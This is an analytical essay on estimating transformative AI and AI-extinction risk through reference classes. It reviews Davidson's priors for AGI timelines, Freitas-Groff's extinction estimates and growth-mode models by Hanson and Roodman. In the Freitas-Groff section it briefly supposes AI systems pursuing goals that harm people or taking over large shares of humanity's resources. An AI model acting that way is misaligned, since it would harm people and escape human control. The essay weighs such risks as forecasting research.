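Von Mises's insured man, Mr. X, belonged to many groups with different death rates. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability as a long-run frequency, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This often helps. For example, an insurer who knows that a customer is 40 and smokes should prefer figures for 40-year-old smokers to figures for all adults.

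The advice doesn't work when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the customer smokes and runs marathons, and the insurer has death rates for smokers and for marathon runners but not for people who do both. Reichenbach thought no formal rule could settle such a case, and that the insurer should collect data on the overlap. A forecaster of transformative AI could look at research fields with very ambitious goals or at industries that have attracted enormous investment. If she keeps narrowing the class by adding AI's other characteristics, she soon reaches one whose only member is AI, and she has no more data to collect.

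In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects the definition of probability as frequency and also versions of the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. He accepts that some versions escape it, but calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their reasoning or actions.

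If probability is a degree of belief and consistency is the only requirement, a person can give transformative AI any probability she likes without consulting a reference class. But she then cannot answer Keynes's question about the grounds for her number. If she also requires her beliefs to match the frequencies she knows, she has to decide which frequencies are relevant, which means choosing a reference class.

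### How well forecasting by analogy works

In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong published an experiment that tested whether people forecast better when they use analogies systematically. They disguised eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid, and asked experts to choose what had happened from a short list of possible decisions. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing.

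Other experts used structured analogies. They listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched each outcome to one of the options. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers, so the experts couldn't override what their analogies implied. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because Green and Armstrong didn't assign experience at random, and those experts may have known more. Working together didn't make the experts more accurate.

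In a 2012 article, Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer described a study in which private equity investors forecast the return on a deal they were considering and then recalled similar past deals. Their forecasts were well above the returns on the deals they recalled. Kahneman had earlier called comparison with similar cases the outside view, as opposed to an inside view built from the details of the case at hand.

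The largest body of data concerns construction. In 2002 the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. British planners later used Flyvbjerg's figures to correct a £255 million estimate for a tram line in Edinburgh. About half of comparable rail projects had cost at least 40% more than planned, and about a fifth had cost at least 57% more. The planners therefore needed a budget of about £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and about £400 million for an 80% chance.

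All these results come from areas where close analogues are easy to find. There have been many pay disputes and many railways, and planners of a new railway face much the same pressures as planners of the last one. None of the researchers tested the method on an event without precedent. Even in Green and Armstrong's experiment, the structured forecasts were wrong more often than right. A forecaster who chooses the method for AI because it works where people can check it is relying on another analogy, between forecasts of railways and forecasts of AI.

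### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this argument in the case of human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that it has no reference class. They add that the difference from other events is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class.

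They place events on a scale by how closely the process behind each one resembles the processes behind past cases. Coin tosses are at one end. They suggest that an insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which drivers she counts, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are further along the scale. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could treat Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015, which looked unique, as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

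People have compared human extinction caused by AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They contrast the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids, where scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones.

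They conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that limits the release of AI models, for example, owes the people who lose by it a better explanation than "the forecasters said 10%." They don't object to these forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies might find them useful.

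A month later, Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that many serious risks lack a clear reference class and that people still have to reason about them. Her example is nuclear escalation. Only one war has involved the use of nuclear weapons, though there have been several close calls. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting escalation to predicting the 2024 American election using only the elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton still recommends making such forecasts because doing so leads people to ask more specific questions, such as how an attempt by Ukraine to retake Crimea would change the risk.

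Hickman also thinks probabilities help people see why they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both consider how they would revise their estimates if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives this attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

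The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If an event has a 1% chance, seeing it happen can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 100, so her estimate could rise no higher than one in 10,000. If she would move to one in a thousand, her present estimate should be at least one in 100,000. The mistake doesn't undermine Hickman's argument, and it shows one advantage of using numbers. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had said only that the risk was negligible but that a large cyberattack would worry her.

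Hickman's other evidence, a Metaculus forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is weaker. The crowd's probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, when some commentators were still predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. But this is a single success, states have invaded their neighbours many times, and anyone could follow the build-up of Russian troops. Narayanan and Kapoor would place this kind of event much closer to the ordinary end of their scale.

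Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader raised a more basic objection, asking why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The lack of a reference class counts against a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as against one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and a government that follows it is still acting on some view of the risk.

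### Five reference classes and their answers

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff gathered the comparisons that people make and calculated what each would imply. The table shows the results for human extinction within 50 years of the arrival of superhuman AGI. Each class contains several estimates, which he averaged, weighting each by how informative he judged it to be.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
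|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and pandemics | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | 1 in 5 billion | 59% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor's insurer had to live with a difference of 20%.

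The range within a class can be just as wide. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived, and Freitas-Groff uses this as one estimate of what happens when a more intelligent species appears. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows none of them has wiped out another species. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.3%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. Counting the same extinctions by genus (a group of related species) instead of by species raises the 50% to 67%.

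The estimates for inventions depend heavily on a prior, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. If n earlier inventions looked threatening but did not cause extinction, this prior gives the next one a 1 / (2n + 2) chance of causing it. That chance is 5% when he groups the inventions into nine broad categories and 0.6% when he counts about 80 separately. Nine categories without an extinction are also weak evidence against much higher risks. If each had carried a 40% chance of extinction, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

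Freitas-Groff based his estimate for existing AI systems on a database of incidents, from which he extrapolated the chance of one that kills eight billion people. None of the statistical distributions he tried passed a test of fit, and he warns readers to be very sceptical of the results. The range for defective products is wide because he couldn't tell which defects are comparable to a catastrophe. The 59% is the share of car models that manufacturers have to recall within 50 years, and the lowest figure is an estimate of the risk of death from contaminated meat.

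The prior also depends on how the estimates from the five classes are combined. Their ordinary weighted average is about 3.8%. Their geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, is about 0.03%, because a few tiny estimates pull it down sharply. With two estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is 5% and the geometric average is 0.1%. Both methods have defenders, and here their results differ by a factor of more than 100.

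The choice of outcome also matters. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI might take over ran from 5% to 60%. Past cases are more useful for this question than for human extinction, which nobody has ever observed, because humans, governments and companies have all taken control of large shares of the world's resources.

Critics of this approach call it "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff concedes that there are many classes to choose from, but replies that some are more plausible than others and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In his collection, someone who puts the risk well above 10% is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, while someone who puts it below 0.01% is treating AI like an asteroid or a pandemic.

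He expects the figures for asteroids and other known threats to be too low for AI because an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might pursue goals that lead it to harm people. A forecaster who accepts this claim about how AI systems will behave has a reason to give less weight to asteroids, but she needs evidence about AI itself to know whether the claim is true.

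## A prior for AGI from the record of ambitious technologies

Forecasters can also use reference classes to estimate when AGI will arrive. The fullest attempt is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined someone who has been in isolation since 1956. Once a year she learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability she could reasonably give to AGI by the end of 2036.

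Davidson's definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the one given earlier, because the programs must match any human and cost no more than a human would. He published the report in March 2021, so his figures assume only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now warns on the report's web page that some of the content may be outdated.

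Davidson's forecast has four inputs. The first-trial probability and the number of virtual successes are the two quantities in the update formula. The start date determines when failures begin to count, and the definition of a trial determines how many have occurred and how many will occur by 2036. Davidson mostly used one virtual success and a start date of 1956. With those settings and calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and one of 1/3000 gives 0.5%. He thought a value outside that range would be hard to justify, and he looked to past projects to narrow the range.

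### What past projects imply

Davidson began with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of the list, it would have a 50% chance of arriving within 75 years, which means a first-trial probability of 1/76.

But the list contains only successes. If 16 other fields had equally ambitious goals and never reached them, only about a fifth of all 27 would have succeeded within 75 years, and the first-trial probability would fall to about 1/300. Davidson chose 1/300 as his conservative estimate partly to allow for such failures, though he didn't count them in this way. That estimate implies a 25% chance of success within 100 years. He also gave an optimistic estimate of 1/50 and a lower bound of 1/3000, which implies a 3% chance within 100 years. He thought it unreasonable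 to go below that bound for a well-funded field whose goal most experts consider feasible.

A second reference class, the other high-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020, provides an upper bound on the first-trial probability. A method that gave all of them a good chance of early success would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposed that there were ten such technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, which gave an upper bound of 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the bound became 1/300. The 1/100 figure is rather high. An expected half a success among ten projects is a 5% chance each, which for a brand-new field means a first-trial probability of about 1/190. A value of 1/100 gives 5% only if the fields have already been trying for about 90 years. Davidson put very little trust in the exact numbers.

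Davidson obtained another upper bound from developments that transformed work and society. AGI would be one such development, so its chance of arriving in a given year can't exceed the chance that any development of this kind occurs. He assumed that two had occurred in history and that the chance of one in a given year was proportional to that year's technological progress.

The best data came from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay unsolved and found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. Davidson doubted, however, that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

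| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to develop | 11 successes, median 75 years | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Ten attempts, few successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
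| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate of solutions | About 1/170 | Least |

Some of these figures conflict. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 is above every upper bound, and the stricter bound of 1/300 rules out the figure from mathematics. Davidson combined them by judgment into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 1.5% at 1/1000, 4.2% at 1/300 and 8.9% at 1/100. He added that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

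Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a shorter illustrated account of the argument, mistakenly lists Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from his best guess. A first-trial probability of 4% would have raised that chance to 15%.

### Counting research instead of years

Davidson's preferred trial, a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, comes from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

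dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier progress makes researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate, which is possible only if φ is less than 1. The solution is then

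A = k R^m, with m = 1 / (1 − φ)

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% increase in R therefore improves the technology by the same percentage. If φ is 1/2, for example, the improvement is always 2.01%. Davidson then assumed that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every 1% increase in R does too. He accepted that this was a substantial assumption, since someone could tie the chance to absolute improvements instead.

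Davidson counted percentage increases in total research, rather than researcher-years, so that the prior wouldn't put most of its probability in one short period. If the total grows by 11% a year, it doubles in less than seven years, so half of all the AI research ever done took place in the last seven. If each researcher-year were a trial, the trials would be concentrated in recent years, and so would the prior's probability. Davidson didn't see why someone who knew so little in 1956 should expect AGI after 50 years of research rather than 30 or 70.

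The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson assumed that his estimate for calendar years was based on typical growth of 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait from 1956 is 299 years at that rate and 121 years at the 11% he estimated for AI. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 therefore nearly doubles, to 16 / (121 + 80), or about 8%.

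The 11% rate comes from the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades. Other sources suggested rates from 3%, which would give a probability of 3.2%, to 21%, which would give a probability of 11%.

### Counting computing power

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson started with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956 and ended with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. The price of computation fell by a factor of 10^11 over that period, so the largest amount used grew by a factor of about 10^17.7.

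To set the first-trial probability, Davidson needed a way to convert between research and computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computation required for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The requirement therefore halved about five and a half times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. His central first-trial probability then implies a median of about 27 tenfold increases in computation before AGI, of which 17.7 had occurred by 2020. At the average pace since 1956, all 27 would take about 99 years.

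The result also depends on how much computation developers will use by 2036. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall by another factor of 100. On that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if developers spend $100 million on the largest training run and 13% if they spend $100 billion.

Davidson raised his central estimate for this version to 15% by adding three models based on biology. These use estimates of the computation in a human brain over 30 years of life (10^24 operations) and in all nervous systems over evolution (10^41). Two of the models start counting only at 10^21 operations, roughly enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks. They therefore treat nearly all the decades since 1956 as uninformative, which is the main reason their forecasts are higher. Davidson said he didn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses behind these models.

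Trials of this kind also tend to be recent. Spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Those six years make up less than a tenth of the period from 1956 to 2020 but contain at least a sixth of its trials. A forecaster who expects spending to keep growing rapidly will predict many more trials by 2036 and a higher chance that one succeeds.

### The combined forecast

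Davidson combined the versions by giving each a weight and then lowering the weights of those that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability. He did this for three sets of inputs.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
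| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Yearly growth in research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Spending on the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson rounded the results for 2036 to a central estimate of 8% and a range of 1% to 18%. The low end comes from choosing several cautious inputs at once and the high end from choosing several bold ones, so the range isn't a confidence interval. He considered both combinations quite extreme. He set all the weights by intuition.

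Epoch AI reads the central forecast as a chance of AGI of about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. Nearly a third of the probability between 2020 and 2100 therefore falls in the first ten years, which Davidson listed as a weakness. The systems of 2021 were a long way from AGI, which made its arrival within a few years less likely, but the formula did not account for that distance.

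### The prior in 2026

Suppose someone believes that there is still no AGI in 2026. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same rules give a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, as calculated earlier, down from 4.2% in 2020. Nearly all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. In 2020, the chance of AGI within ten years was 2.7%, so the six extra failures make almost no difference.

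Counting each researcher-year as a trial gives a chance of 5.0% if research has grown by 11% a year and continues to do so. The chance is 8.5% if the total has instead grown since 2020 by 21% a year, the highest rate in Davidson's sources, and continues to do so.

The forecast for computing power has gone out of date fastest. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so one company had already passed the spending that Davidson's cautious scenario allowed for 2036. Suppose the largest training run grew a thousandfold between 2020 and 2026. Using Davidson's exchange rate and leaving out his biological models, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.0% if the largest run grows another hundredfold by then, and 7.7% if it grows ten-thousandfold. These figures would change by less than half a percentage point if the growth up to 2026 had been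 a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold instead. In this model, past growth counts as failed trials, so rapid growth before 2026 doesn't make AGI by 2036 more likely unless it continues.

These results are close to Davidson's advance calculation that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. The two figures imply that he gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025. Its absence is therefore no evidence that his prior was good. A sceptic who had given AGI a 0.5% chance of arriving in those years would have predicted the outcome slightly better, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 in her favour.

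All these figures depend on the claim that nobody has built AGI, which some people now dispute. A system might outperform most people on most tests and still not meet Davidson's definition, because it fails at some kinds of work, falls short of the best humans or costs more than they do. Someone who says that AGI has arrived may be using an easier definition and so describing a different event. Davidson's prior offers little help in moving between definitions, since he conceded that he would probably choose the same inputs for a slightly easier or harder one.

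A forecaster might also be unsure whether a present system satisfies the strict definition of AGI. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one does and, if none does, a 5% chance that AGI arrives by 2036. Her total is 14.5%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from her opinion of existing systems. Davidson's isolated forecaster couldn't form such an opinion, because she learns only whether AGI has been developed each year. She couldn't distinguish a year in which researchers came very close to AGI from a year like 1957.

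### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious criticism is that the evidence is a few hand-picked cases. Davidson largely agreed. He chose the four classes because he could extract a number from each, didn't claim they were the most relevant, and called all the arguments fairly weak. But he argued that several weak arguments can together narrow the range of reasonable values. That works best when their errors are independent, and one person chose the classes, interpreted them and judged their relevance, already knowing how AI had developed. A list of ambitious goals that included the failures would be considerably better, and Davidson recommended compiling one. He also suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this to later researchers.

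Critics can also object that Davidson sometimes adjusted his inputs until the output looked reasonable. He openly said he did this with the number of virtual successes. One of his reasons against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 was that they would by now have made him too confident that AGI is impossible. His 8% therefore can't independently confirm the view of someone who already found 8% plausible.

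If the formula counts calendar years, someone who in 2020 gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must also think that the reasonable median forecast in 1956 was a wait of about 1,500 years. Many people who would readily say "1%" might hesitate to defend a 1,500-year median.

A related worry is that the same method would give a fair chance to almost anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that this discovery would need different inputs, because no serious field is looking for the stone, people who did look for it failed for centuries, and it is much more likely than AGI to be impossible. This is a good answer, but it confirms that the result depends almost entirely on the inputs, since the formula alone gives no way to distinguish a promising project from a hopeless one.

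Others complain that the method ignores the best evidence, which is what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Davidson left this out deliberately because he wanted a starting probability that people could revise, and he advised them to rely on it less the more they trusted other evidence. For example, nobody needs a prior for a phone's release date if the company has already announced it. He expected surveys of AI researchers to raise the probability for the coming decades. He expected the probability for the next few years to fall because existing systems couldn't do things like run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research. A forecaster in 2026 has to check whether that is still true before lowering the probability for the same reason.

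### The burden of proof

Davidson's prior was most useful in an argument about how much evidence a forecast of AGI needs. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky discussed the common reaction that transformative AI this century is "too wild" to take seriously. He thought that people who react this way are usually making a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, if a founder says that her company will be the next Google, they think of all the other start-ups whose founders said the same. The comparison gives them a prior, and she has to show why her company is different.

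Karnofsky used Davidson's forecast as one such prior for AI and compared it with his own probabilities. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio needed to move from Davidson's figure to Karnofsky's.

| Date | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | More than 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
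| 2100 | 20% | About two-thirds | 8 |

Karnofsky concluded that Davidson's figures were "not much lower" than his own, so the burden of proof was not enormous. That is clearly right for 2036. The later dates require stronger evidence, but it can still be ordinary evidence, since two independent findings as strong as the one about Anna's tunnel would give a ratio of 9. The two sets of figures also refer to slightly different events, because Karnofsky was forecasting AI that can automate the work of advancing science and technology, which could arrive before AGI in Davidson's sense.

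A different comparison requires much stronger evidence. Karnofsky also claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humanity may have thousands of centuries, and only one can be the most important. After allowing for how early in history we probably live, he put the prior for any given century at about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15% requires a likelihood ratio of about 176. He replied that this century is unusual in ways anyone can see without studying AI, such as how recently people began trying to build it.

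Davidson's prior is therefore a reasonable answer to someone who considers AGI within a few decades too strange to discuss, but it gives little support to anyone who expects AGI soon. To move from Davidson's 4.6% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster in 2026 needs evidence that is about 21 times more probable if AGI will arrive by then than if it will not. The number of past failures can't provide that evidence, so it has to come from the technology itself or its effects on the world.

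## A prior from past changes in the pace of economic growth

A forecaster can also compare transformative AI to past events with similar effects, instead of to earlier technologies. Karnofsky defines it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the world economy grew much faster after each. There are hardly any other cases, but three forecasters have used much the same historical figures to estimate when growth will next speed up. One expects it within decades, while one version of another's model implies a wait of thousands of years.

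### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of history into a few periods of steady growth, or modes. Within a mode, world output doubles at regular intervals. Very rarely, a faster way of producing things takes over and the doubling time drops.

Hanson needed a rule for how an old mode and a new one combine. If x is the contribution of the old mode and y that of the new one, his formula is

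total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, total output is the sum of the two contributions. If a is large, total output is close to the larger contribution, so the switch is sudden. If a is just above 0, the switch is very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which also made farming more productive.

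| Mode | Start of dominance | Doubling time | Doublings of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | about 140 times |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years. Industry has such a late date because its transition is very slow. In this fit, its contribution overtakes the older one only in 2020.

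Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. If it is faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The earlier forecaster who expected growth to rise tenfold after a transition had never observed such a jump, and Hanson's ratios are an attempt to supply the missing evidence. But the ratios depend on the form of the model. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four modes, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, the next doubling time could be anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years.

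The date is even less certain. Industry has already produced more doublings of output than hunting or farming did, so on that measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson then counted how often a mode's own contribution doubles while it is dominant, which gave dates of 2067 or 2075, or 2120 if the comparison is with brain growth. In the revised version of December 2000, Hanson writes that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

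Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The four-mode sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. It has since overestimated growth. It implies a doubling time of about 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but output took 19 years to double, or about 16 with the allowance for better products that Hanson's data included.

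### Doublings as a clock

A contestant in a Metaculus essay competition used Hanson's figures to estimate only when the present phase will end. The essayist measured each phase in doublings of output because the phases' lengths vary far less in doublings than in years. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, and industry has lasted about ten so far.

The first model assumes that the number of doublings in a phase, D, follows a Pareto distribution:

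P(D > d) = (1 + d)^(−α)

In this model, the longer a phase has lasted, the less likely it is to end during the next doubling. The distribution has a heavy tail, so it gives extremely long phases a substantial probability. The exponent α is unknown, and the essay uses a prior for it proportional to 1/α, the same form that Sevilla and Erdil used for rates.

Each completed phase multiplies the prior by the density of its length, and the unfinished phase multiplies it by the probability of lasting at least ten doublings. The result is proportional to α e^(−6.83α), where 6.83 is the sum of the logarithms of 9.9, 8.5 and 11. Averaging over α gives

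P(at least m more doublings) = [6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + m) / 11))]²

The chance that the phase will end within two more doublings, or roughly 40 years at the present pace, is therefore about 5%. The median time until it ends is about 175 more doublings, or 3,500 years, by which time output would be about 5 × 10^52 times today's level. The essayist doubted that growth on anything like this scale is physically possible and preferred an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a phase ending is the same in every doubling.

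With the same kind of prior, the exponential version reduces to Sevilla and Erdil's formula for repeated events, with doublings in place of years:

P(at least m more doublings) = (1 + m / 26.4)^(−2)

Here 26.4 is the number of doublings so far in all three phases, and 2 is the number of transitions. With this formula, the chance of a transition within two doublings is 14%, and the median wait is 11 doublings, or about 220 years. To reach even odds on a transition that soon, a forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6, compared with about 20 under the Pareto model. The essayist thought that AI progress at the time was evidence with a likelihood ratio far below 6.

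With so few phases, the prior still matters a lot. If the forecaster treats all rates of transition as equally likely, the exponent in the formula rises from 2 to 3, as if she had seen one more transition. The 14% rises to 20%, and the median wait falls to seven doublings.

Neither distribution uses the fact that hunting and farming lasted for almost the same number of doublings. Two draws from an exponential distribution would be this close only about 9% of the time. If phases tend to end after eight or nine doublings, the industrial phase is overdue to end, but two cases are too few to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

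These are also probabilities of faster growth from any cause. The essayist thought that if a transition happened within the next century or so, there was a 65% chance that AI would cause it. The exponential model gives about a 29% chance of a transition within five doublings, so the chance of one caused by AI is about 19%.

### Acceleration without a transition

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, did without separate phases. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single random process to world output since 10,000 BC. In simple form, his equation is

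growth rate of output = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is the level of output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for decay. If B is 0, average growth is constant. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. There is a good economic reason to expect this, since a larger economy produces more new ideas and any number of people can use the same idea at once.

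Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, and without shocks or decay, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14 and the one after that takes 9. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years, so output becomes infinite by the end of that period. Roodman calls this an explosion. Starting from output in 2019, his median date for it is 2047, and the probability that it never happens is about 10^−69.

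He doesn't believe that output can become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model will break down at some point, and that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. That instability could also lead to collapse. In a related simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up, and output fell to zero just as it was about to explode.

This model treats farming and industry as fluctuations around one accelerating trend, not as separate transitions. The forecaster no longer has to guess the growth rate of an economy she hasn't seen, because the model assumes that the same constants apply throughout. The tiny probability of no explosion depends on that assumption, just as the bell curve's tiny probability of 30% growth did.

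Roodman tested the assumption by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking how unusual the next figure was. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account, he reports that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from the years up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier rise. If the model were right, the chance of any three given consecutive figures all being above the 90th percentile would be one in 1,000. The figures since 1990 have been unusually low by the same test. One set of constants therefore doesn't seem to fit both the industrial revolution and the steadier growth of recent decades.

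Roodman's median date for the explosion also moved, from 2031 with data up to 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data made it 16 years later. For a smooth curve with B = 0.55, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left before the explosion). An explosion in 2047 would therefore require growth of about 9% in 2026, roughly three times the actual rate.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found, apparently with some humour, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the annual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

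### One record and several forecasts

The table compares what the models imply, assuming 20 years per doubling for the two versions from Metaculus.

| Model | What stays the same over time | Typical date or wait | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's modes | Size of the jumps and growth within each mode | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | Not stated |
| Pareto phases | Distribution of doublings per phase, with a heavy tail | 3,500 years | 8% |
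| Exponential phases | Chance of a transition per doubling | 220 years | 23% |
| Roodman's process | Response of growth to the size of the economy | 2047 | Nearly 100% |

The events differ slightly, since a new phase need not be an explosion, but the disagreement comes mostly from what each model holds constant. A forecaster who trusts the Pareto and exponential versions equally gets a 16% chance of a transition by 2100. If she also gives Roodman's model a weight of 20%, her forecast doubles to 32%, and most of that comes from a model she thinks is probably wrong.

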